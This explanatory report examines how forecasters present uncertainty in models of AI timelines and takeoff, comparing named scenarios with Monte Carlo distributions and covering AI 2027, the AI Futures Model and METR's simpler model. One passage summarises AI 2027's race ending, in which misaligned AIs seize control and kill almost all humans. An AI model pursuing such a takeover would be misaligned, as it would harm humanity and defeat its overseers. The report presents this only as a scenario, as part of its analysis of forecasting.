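# Scenarios or probability distributions: how to present parameter uncertainty in models of AI takeoff and compute growth

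## What AI growth models are uncertain about, and two ways to show it

Quantitative models of AI progress use equations to turn assumptions about computing power, algorithms and research effort into dates and growth curves. Some predict the year AI will reach a given level of ability. Others describe takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some research or work to far exceeding human ability. Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs, and a modest change to one can shift the result by years.

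Modellers show parameter uncertainty in two main ways. A named scenario is one complete set of input values with a label, such as "fast" or "high-cost", and it usually comes without a probability. A stochastic projection is a distribution of results. To produce one, the modeller runs the model thousands of times with random inputs, which is called Monte Carlo simulation, and reports how often each result occurs. Pension, budget and monetary agencies have long used both formats, and AI modellers now do too.

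### From growth rates to dates

Most of these models centre on effective compute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train an AI system. Developers can get more out of each operation by improving their algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method produces an equally capable system with a tenth of the operations, a training run of the same size counts as ten times as much effective compute.

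A compute-growth model projects effective compute forward until it reaches a required level. In an older example, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, the user sets how much money developers invest in training, how much performance a dollar of hardware buys, how fast algorithms improve, and how much compute a transformative AI system requires. Investment and price-performance together determine the physical FLOP available in a year. Adjusting that for better algorithms gives effective FLOP, and comparing effective FLOP with the requirement gives the probability that someone trains such a system in each year.

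Without the details, the forecast is a division:

years to arrival = gap ÷ yearly growth

Modellers measure both quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because compute grows by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the yearly gain from algorithms at about 3×, or 0.5 orders, a figure that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) treats as canonical. Together, these make effective compute grow about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders. If the required level is 6 orders above today's, AI reaches it in 5 years at that rate.

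The same division works with other measures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, gives a three-input forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies, in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). One of the forecasters puts uplift at 2× today, expects the part above 1 to double every 5 months, and takes 20× as the mark of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

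A takeoff model adds a feedback loop. Once AI can do part of AI research, better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, and the growth rate changes along the way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a small model of this kind with eight inputs in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main equation gives the rate S′ at which software efficiency S improves:

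S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much of their time when f is 50 percent and a hundred times as much when f is 99 percent. The exponent α, between about 0.1 and 0.35 in METR's ranges, shrinks that effect because extra labour brings diminishing returns. At an α of 0.2, a hundred times as much labour on each remaining task speeds up software progress only 2.5-fold if nothing else changes. ζ measures the returns to compute, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better.

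In another equation, the share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, passes the level at which AI can do half the tasks. Better software raises effective compute and therefore f, which frees people for the remaining tasks and makes software improve faster still.

Whether such a loop speeds up on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on r, the returns to software research. It measures how much software progress extra research effort produces. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, good ideas become scarce faster than AI can supply new researchers, and the loop slows down.

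### Sources of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of a model's input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The estimates a researcher gathered for Epoch AI's newsletter have error bars from about 1.1× to 300× a year. A statistical analysis in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated about 6×. MIRI found 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025, but it measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute a developer needs to match an ability some model already has. It also included post-training, the later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out. The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date too fast to show long trends.

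The researcher who gathered the estimates for the newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. These are personal estimates, not official Epoch AI figures. If training compute still grows 5× a year and the gap is still 6 orders of magnitude, the division above gives a wait of 6.0 years at the low end of the interval, 3.5 years at the best guess and 2.5 years at the high end.

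The feedback loop is also hard to measure, even where it is already running. Between August and October 2026 a METR team spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. Modellers therefore have to guess today's value of f as well as its future values.

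A growth rate can be right on average and wrong in any given year. AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, but Epoch AI's data show that it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These yearly variations partly cancel out, while an error in the average rate accumulates. Suppose growth in each year strays from its average by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, independently of the other years. After five years, the total is uncertain by about 1.1 orders. If instead the yearly rate is constant but itself uncertain by 0.5 orders, the total after five years is uncertain by 2.5. The uncertainty in long AI forecasts therefore comes mostly from the parameters.

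Modellers can also have the equations wrong. The standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible because some steps have to wait for others. For example, no number of extra engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. This ceiling rises as the tools for dividing and recombining work improve. If it rises as fast as research effort, automating research leads to the usual explosion. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support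 ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured which of these holds.

Another structural dispute concerns algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress works this way, AI researchers without new chips would achieve less than past trends suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The growth of compute is uncertain in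 the same way. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a straight extrapolation puts one very large cluster of chips around 2030, and adding a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute delays it to about 2035.

Whether an uncertainty counts as a parameter or a structural choice depends partly on how the modeller writes the model. Trammell's ceiling becomes one more parameter if a modeller writes it into the equations. METR's note gives an example from the AI Futures Project's larger model, where a single input determines whether AI's ability to handle long coding tasks grows exponentially or faster. Changing that input can move the projected date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A stochastic projection can cover only the uncertainties that someone has made into inputs, so the modeller's full uncertainty is at least as wide as the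 projection, unless the modeller has widened it by hand.

Forecasts usually treat policy as a condition, meaning that the projection holds only if a stated assumption does, such as unchanged law in a budget forecast. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. It concedes that it was previously unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite of what its documentation implied. It could have given a slowdown a probability and drawn it at random like any other input, but judged the conditional forecast more informative. The effect left out this way can be considerable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that moving compute away from capabilities research from January 2027, with a 15 percent cap, would delay the intelligence explosion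 by about a year.

### How modellers make each format

The builder of a named scenario starts by listing drivers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, first identified 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI, and compared this step to Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The builder then keeps the drivers that matter most, gives them mutually consistent values, and writes up or computes the result. In a numerical model, each named scenario is a single run.

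A few runs cover only a small fraction of the possible input combinations. Vose Software's reference page *What is Monte Carlo simulation?* gives the example of a spreadsheet model with nine uncertain inputs and three values for each, which has 3^9, or 19,683, combinations. Any one of them is improbable, and a detailed story is even more so. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that many of its concrete details were unlikely, as the details of any particular future must be, but that its main points were what the authors thought most probable. Lifland added that, for the date, one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

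To make a stochastic projection, the modeller decides which inputs are uncertain, gives each a probability distribution, and decides whether to draw them independently or correlate them. The modeller then runs the model many times and reads the range off the results. Vivarium's *Uncertainty analyses* sets out these steps for a simulation of tobacco policy, but they would work for any model. METR's small model uses triangular distributions, which need only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. It draws the inputs independently and plots 40 runs, which is enough to see the shape of the distribution but too few to estimate its tails, since the lowest tenth consists of four runs. METR's note calls the input ranges "basically educated guesses".

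The choice of distribution can change a model's results even when the range stays the same. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, simulates the aftermath of automated AI research with random values for three main inputs: the initial speed-up, the returns r, and the distance to the physical limits of software, which it puts at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It gives r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, which assigns equal probability to equal ratios. The median is therefore 1.2, three times the minimum and a third of the maximum. About 58 percent of the distribution lies above the threshold of 1, which agrees with Forethought's statement that progress will accelerate with a probability of about 60 percent. A uniform distribution over the same range would put 81 percent above the threshold, with no change in the evidence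 about r.

A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the runs falls, so 10 percent of runs lie below the 10th percentile. A percentile range is the interval between two percentiles. The range often runs from the 10th to the 90th, which holds 80 percent of the runs. To draw a fan chart, the modeller computes several percentiles for each future year and shades the space between them. The resulting bands widen into the future, and each covers a stated share of the probability. The edge of a band does not trace a single run, because different runs fall at the 10th percentile in different years.

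Whatever the format, most publishers put one result first. This central case can be the mode (the most likely value), the median (the value with half the probability on each side), the mean (the probability-weighted average) or a median-input run (the model's output when every input is set to its median). The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives three of these, a modal year, a median arrival date and an arrival date with median parameters, and notes that the last can differ significantly from the median of the simulations.

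### A worked example

A simple calculation, dividing the gap by yearly growth, shows how far apart these results can be. Suppose the gap is lognormal, with a median of 6 orders of magnitude and a log-spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm) of 0.5. A lognormal quantity has a logarithm that follows a bell curve, so it never falls below zero and has a long upper tail. With these values, the gap has an 80 percent chance of being between 3.2 and 11.4 orders. Suppose yearly growth is also lognormal, with a median of 1.2 orders and a log-spread of 0.4. Its 80 percent range is then 0.7 to 2.0 orders, or about 5-fold to 100-fold a year.

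If the two inputs are independent, the arrival time is also lognormal, and no simulation is needed. Its median is 6 ÷ 1.2 = 5.0 years, and its log-spread is √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, which is larger than either input's log-spread but smaller than their sum.

| Result | Years to arrival | Chance of arrival sooner |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast" scenario | 1.6 | 3.6% |
| 10th percentile | 2.2 | 10% |
| Mode | 3.3 | 26% |
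| Median | 5.0 | 50% |
| Median-input run | 5.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.1 | 63% |
| 90th percentile | 11.4 | 90% |
| "Slow" scenario | 15.8 | 96.4% |

The mode, median and mean of the same forecast differ by almost three years. A few very long waits pull the mean up, and the mode is low because the distribution is concentrated on the early side. The mode, which is the fourth year from now, has only a 15 percent chance of being the year AI arrives, and there is a 64 percent chance that AI arrives later. A newspaper could still fairly call it the most likely date, which would mislead readers who took it to mean that AI will probably arrive by then.

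Setting both inputs to their medians gives the median answer here only because the model is so simple. The answer always rises with the gap and falls with growth, and both inputs are symmetric on the logarithmic scale. Even in this model, the same approach fails for means and modes. With both inputs at their means, the model gives 5.2 years, but the true mean is 6.1. With both at their modes, it gives 4.6 years, but the true mode is 3.3.

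The "fast" scenario sets each input at its favourable 10 percent point, a gap of 3.2 orders of magnitude and growth of 2.0 orders a year. The "slow" scenario sets each at its unfavourable 10 percent point. The results, 1.6 and 15.8 years, enclose 93 percent of the probability, not the 80 percent that the input ranges might suggest. The chance of a result faster than the fast scenario is 3.6 percent, and the chance of one slower than the slow scenario is the same. Because the inputs are independent, the chance that both are beyond their favourable 10 percent points is only 1 percent. The chance of a faster result is higher than that because one very favourable input can make up for an ordinary one. Scenarios built this way become more extreme as the number of inputs grows. With eight independent inputs of equal weight, all at their favourable 10 percent points, the chance of a more favourable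 result would be about 1 in 7,000.

This changes if the inputs are linked. If a smaller gap always goes with faster growth, the "fast" and "slow" scenarios lie at the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the 80 percent range is 1.6 to 15.8 years. The three scenarios of the US Social Security Trustees raise the same question about linked and independent inputs on a larger scale. The link can also run the other way. A generous measure of algorithmic progress makes yearly growth look fast, but it may also make the required level of effective compute look more distant, because modellers use the same measure for both. If a larger gap always went with faster growth, the errors would nearly cancel, and the 80 percent range would shrink to between 4.4 and 5.7 years. So the same distributions for the two inputs can produce a range little more than one year wide or about fourteen years wide, depending on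 an assumption that the final chart doesn't show.

A fan chart of the same example would show effective compute instead of the arrival date, with a central line that climbs 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The 80 percent band runs from 0.7 to 2.0 orders above today's level after one year and from 3.6 to 10.0 after five. The band widens in proportion to time because the uncertain quantity is a constant growth rate. If the only uncertainty were year-to-year variation, the band would widen with the square root of time. The chart would show the uncertain gap only if the modeller drew it as a separate horizontal band.

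### When median inputs miss the median

Takeoff models contain thresholds, which can make a run with median inputs badly misleading. Suppose that takeoff lasts 3 years if the returns to software research exceed 1 and Trammell's ceiling rises fast enough, and 10 years otherwise. Suppose also that the two conditions are independent and each has a probability of 60 percent.

The median-input run sets each condition to its median. Each is more likely than not to hold, so both hold in that run and takeoff lasts 3 years. In a simulation, both hold in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of runs. Takeoff lasts 10 years in the other 64 percent, so the median and mode are both 10 years. The mean is 7.5 years, which occurs in no run. A publisher could present 3, 7.5 or 10 years as the central case and describe the choice correctly each time.

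The same problem can arise with higher probabilities, since four independent conditions at 80 percent each all hold only 41 percent of the time. The error can also go in the opposite direction. If either of two independent conditions were enough for a 3-year takeoff, and each had a probability of 40 percent, the median-input run would give 10 years, while 64 percent of the simulations would give 3. Dependence between the inputs also affects the result. If the two 60 percent conditions always held or failed together, both would hold in 60 percent of runs, and the median would drop from 10 years to 3.

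## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has used both a scenario and probability distributions for the same question. In April 2025 it published a single detailed scenario alongside numerical forecasts whose medians were later than the scenario's date. In December 2025 it released the AI Futures Model, which readers can run with their own inputs. It revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Its forecasters have written at length about how readers misunderstood them and about the errors in their own models.

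### One date with several meanings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the course of AI from mid-2025 to about 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. AI systems take over coding at the leading American company in early 2027, and by December they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then has two endings. In one, the company races on, and misaligned AIs gain control of nearly everything and kill almost all humans in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to be aligned. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told the AXRP podcast that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were.

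There was only one date, however. When the team began writing in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that announced the scenario, Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. The scenario's front page called it the team's "best guess".

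So 2027 was the lead author's former median, his current mode and a fast case for some of his colleagues. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland thinks the title contributed to the public's focus on dates, which was stronger than the team had expected. Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median.

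Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast came early and went straight into the story, but that the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late. By then, moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so those forecasts did not generate the story and mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

Lifland also explained that a scenario built from the most likely event in each month is unlikely as a whole, because it is too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, such a scenario will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63 percent. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, but notes that each one would have given critics an improbable detail to attack.

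### The first timelines model and titotal's critique

The forecasts that accompanied the scenario included a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company would be if each of its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. One version of the model started from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which an AI's success rate falls to a set level such as 50 percent. It extrapolated this to the length that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

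The main choice was the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time, while on a superexponential curve each takes less time than the last. Lifland gave 45 percent probability to each of these and 10 percent to slower growth. His argument for the superexponential curve is that AI should eventually do better than humans at tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

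A superexponential curve of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. Measurements of present ability therefore influence the result less than a reader might assume.

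In mid-2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, attacked the model on these and other grounds. The critic pointed out that a graph the project had publicised did not represent the curves the model's simulations produced, and suggested that the scenario had spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Almost a million people visited the website in the first weeks. In the discussion afterwards, one reader objected that a singularity that determined the median should not have been mentioned only in a table. The authors agreed that they should have made the superexponential assumption more prominent, but denied having hidden it.

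In their reply, they conceded some of titotal's technical points, changed the model, and apologised for having updated the forecast quietly. They did not accept that publishing a model at that stage of polish had been unreasonable, or that the critique overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they expected no significant change in their overall median, but they later added that one was plausible. In July 2025 Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Lifland told AXRP that an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had also found problems in it.

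The dispute over the graph matters for anyone who publishes a stochastic projection, because readers assume the model produced any curve on a forecast chart. If nobody can say whether the curve is a median, a single run or a drawing, readers can't check it against the distribution.

### A model that readers can adjust

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 covers both timelines and takeoff, and has three stages. The first predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive. It extrapolates METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then projects how fast effective compute will grow. This growth depends on the supply of chips and researchers, whose growth the model projects will slow, and on how much AI already speeds up research.

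The next stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers. Besides coding, this researcher needs research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to carry out, but the company still has limited compute to run them on. The speed of this stage therefore depends mostly on how good the AI's taste is at the start and how quickly it improves.

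In the final stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The milestones are TED-AI (Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI), which is the project's definition of AGI, and artificial superintelligence. A superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the acceleration fades and AI companies need much more compute to get there.

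The AI Futures Model examines whether improvements in research taste alone could keep research accelerating. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas become harder to find. With all of Lifland's inputs at their medians, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the previous one, so taste alone would not be enough. In 38 percent of the simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17 percent, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the older takeoff model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

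The simulations draw the inputs at random, but the inputs that control progress in coding are correlated with those that control progress in research taste, because quick progress in one makes quick progress in the other more likely. As a result, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur in the same runs. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share in which doublings shorten as steeply as in the older model rises from 17 to 35 percent. Separate charts of arrival dates and takeoff speeds would not show this relationship.

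The model's website lets readers change the inputs, but by default it displays one trajectory, the run with median inputs. Until January 2026 those medians were Lifland's, and the default trajectory showed no taste-driven acceleration, although one occurs in more than a third of Lifland's simulations.

### The press errors of January 2026

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and several other publications ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied that these stories contained errors. It said that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident that a milestone would come in 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's median-input run. They had also attributed the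 website's default date to Kokotajlo, although a note in the corner of the page attributed the inputs to Lifland. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

The authors accepted part of the blame for the comparison of different statistics, which they called wrong but "tricky" because they had not prominently reported their new mode or their old medians. In the correction, they distinguished the modal year, the median arrival date and the arrival date with median parameters. They also distinguished a model's output from an "all-things-considered" forecast, which a forecaster reaches by adjusting that output using judgement. Only a model can be run with median parameters, because an all-things-considered forecast has no parameters to set.

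The table compares the old and new figures. For both forecasters, the new modal year is the one Lifland gave on AXRP in early 2026.

| Statistic | Forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Median | AGI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Median | AGI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Median-input run | Superhuman coder, Lifland's inputs | January 2027 (superexponential) or September 2028 (exponential) | December 2031 |

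The mode had moved from 2027 by only one or two years. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, if "2028" with no month given means the middle of the year, as the project assumes. Comparing the 2027 mode with the run that ends in December 2031 wrongly suggests a delay of four to five years. That comparison also mixes two milestones, since the mode was for AGI and the run was for a superhuman coder.

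Lifland's model did move by about that much, as the bottom row shows. His own forecast for the superhuman coder moved less, because he had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025 the model's median was December 2028, while his own was already 2030.

Stating a probability would have prevented most of the confusion. Lifland said in early 2026 that Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20 percent. That figure is hard to report as either a confident prediction or a retraction.

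The project then changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. This removed the confusion between the two forecasters, but the default was still a run on median inputs, and readers had to work out for themselves that such a run differs from a median forecast. The team had also written to the publications. Only one answered, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

### What the distribution leaves out

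Lifland's personal forecast has coding automation arriving later than his model does, followed by a faster takeoff, so readers who saw only the simulations would have missed both adjustments. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030, the model's result, to mid-2032. He thought the model probably contained mistakes he did not know about, and that a shortage of training data could slow progress in ways it did not cover. For TED-AI he moved the date about 1.5 years earlier than the model's output, because the model ignores the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. He also raised the probability that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years from 43 to 60 percent.

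Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9 percent chance that things would go "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He also disclosed that he had private information which he expected to shorten his timelines, but outsiders cannot check an adjustment of that kind.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, wrote his corrections as rules. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030. He found this overconfident and reduced it to 60 percent. He then gave every simulated takeoff a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, and gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months. The maximum represents faster chip production, and the minimum represents unknown steps that must happen in sequence.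 The numbers are still guesses, but another modeller could reproduce his corrections or change them.

The distributions are also heavily skewed toward later dates. Lifland's all-things-considered 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder in December 2025 were 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. The 10th percentile is 5 years before the median, and the 90th is more than 52 years after it. The model's 90th percentile was 2062, which Lifland manually moved 23 years later. The tail is long mainly because compute and research staff cannot keep growing at their present rates. If AI has not automated research by the early 2030s, growth in both slows and each further step takes longer.

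Because of this skew, new evidence does not always narrow the forecast. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should shrink on average as data come in. But if progress were slower than expected, the forecasters might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years of the tail.

Skew also makes medians hard to combine. In early 2026, Lifland's median date was 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for TED-AI, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Subtracting the first date from the second therefore gives a takeoff more than twice as long as his median estimate. This happens because both the wait for the Automated Coder and the step from there to TED-AI have long tails, and a long delay in either one pushes back the date of TED-AI.

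Uncertainty about the equations is more serious. The authors broke down the five-year difference between the median-input runs of the old and new models, using the superexponential version. New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon, accounted for about one year, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for another. About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the old model did not properly account for diminishing returns and contained a bug. The last year came from treating compute for experiments as a separate input. So about three of the five years came from changes to the model's structure, which random sampling of the old model's inputs could not have captured.

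The project also left its policy assumption open until August 2026, when it settled on its no-slowdown condition. A change in a median between December 2025 and August 2026 therefore reflects, to an unknown extent, a change in what the date means. The condition also matters because the authors recommend slowing AI down. If governments took that advice, the forecast would no longer apply, and a later arrival would not count against it.

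### METR's smaller model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built the eight-input model described earlier as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 inputs. Kwa admired the larger model's detail but warned that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand. His main example was the "doubling difficulty growth factor", the input that can move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049 on its own.

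The factor is the ratio of the extra effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon to that needed for the one before, with both measured in orders of magnitude. An AI that can do one-hour tasks needs 12 doublings to reach tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two working years. With a factor of 1, those doublings take 12 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling alone. The multiple is 7.2 with a factor of 0.9, 4.7 with 0.8 and 21 with 1.1. The slowdown in compute growth magnifies these differences, since any doublings that remain in the 2030s take longer.

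Lifland set the factor partly by intuition, comparing how hard it seemed to go from a one-minute task to a five-minute task with going from a hundred-year task to a five-hundred-year one. He also gave some weight to past data. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle such a parameter. The authors' own tests show a smaller but still large effect. When Kokotajlo switched to a purely exponential curve and kept his other inputs, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a faster doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, the exponential curve gave 2030.

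Kwa left out the time horizon and made three assumptions he considered conservative: the time horizon does not drive superexponential growth, AI never automates quite all research tasks, and faster work on one task cannot make up for slow work on another. The median simulation still passes 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the project, puts little weight on the exact date and more on the finding that a simpler model gives the same broad conclusions.

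In his sensitivity analysis, the date of 99 percent automation depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and on how much more efficient AI must become to automate a further share of research. A high value for only one of these does not usually push the date past 2036, but high values for both do. The smaller model does not treat research taste separately, so it does not model takeoff after the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. The larger model needs about six more inputs to cover research taste.

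The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in August. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and that disagreement over the shape of the curve can produce very different predictions. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, and they mix the results with those from time horizons and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because he guessed the inputs for all of them. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results when choosing the inputs.

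### The 2026 updates

One advantage of the scenario over the distributions is that people can grade it early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July. The 2025 figure depends on the averaging method, and is 75 or 84 percent with the mean or median taken over individual predictions instead of categories. At 65 percent, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A distribution of arrival dates with a median in 2030 gives readers little to check in its first year, unless the modeller also publishes what the simulations imply for the near future.

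The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier between January and April, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements had led both to shorten their assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. These changes reversed much of the delay that newspapers had reported in January.

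The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical pace. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive one from August, the probability of a speedup that large by November was below 4 percent, so the model, which had replaced one that was too fast, now looked too slow.

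The authors then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating research speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
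| Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ by only two months, depending on whether they come from a single run or from a distribution that accounts for uncertainty in the inputs, while the choice of method changes the date by more than a year.

The top row shows that a distribution, unlike a single scenario, can be revised without rebuilding the model, by keeping only the simulations that agree with new evidence. But the surviving runs came from the tail of the distribution, where the result depends heavily on guesses about the extreme values of the inputs. The result also depends on the choice of evidence. Additionally requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the predicted arrival later.

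All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That range gives probabilities for one event, but a reader could easily mistake it for a percentile range. The forecasters estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. At the low end of that range, the August model would not have been so far off.

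Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which gives little evidence about the step from there to TED-AI. That step may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI, and people who expect a long wait usually cite such obstacles. Tadepalli also argues that growth in the compute available for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. The November evidence bears on the model's first two stages, but most of the disagreement about 2027 concerns the last stage.

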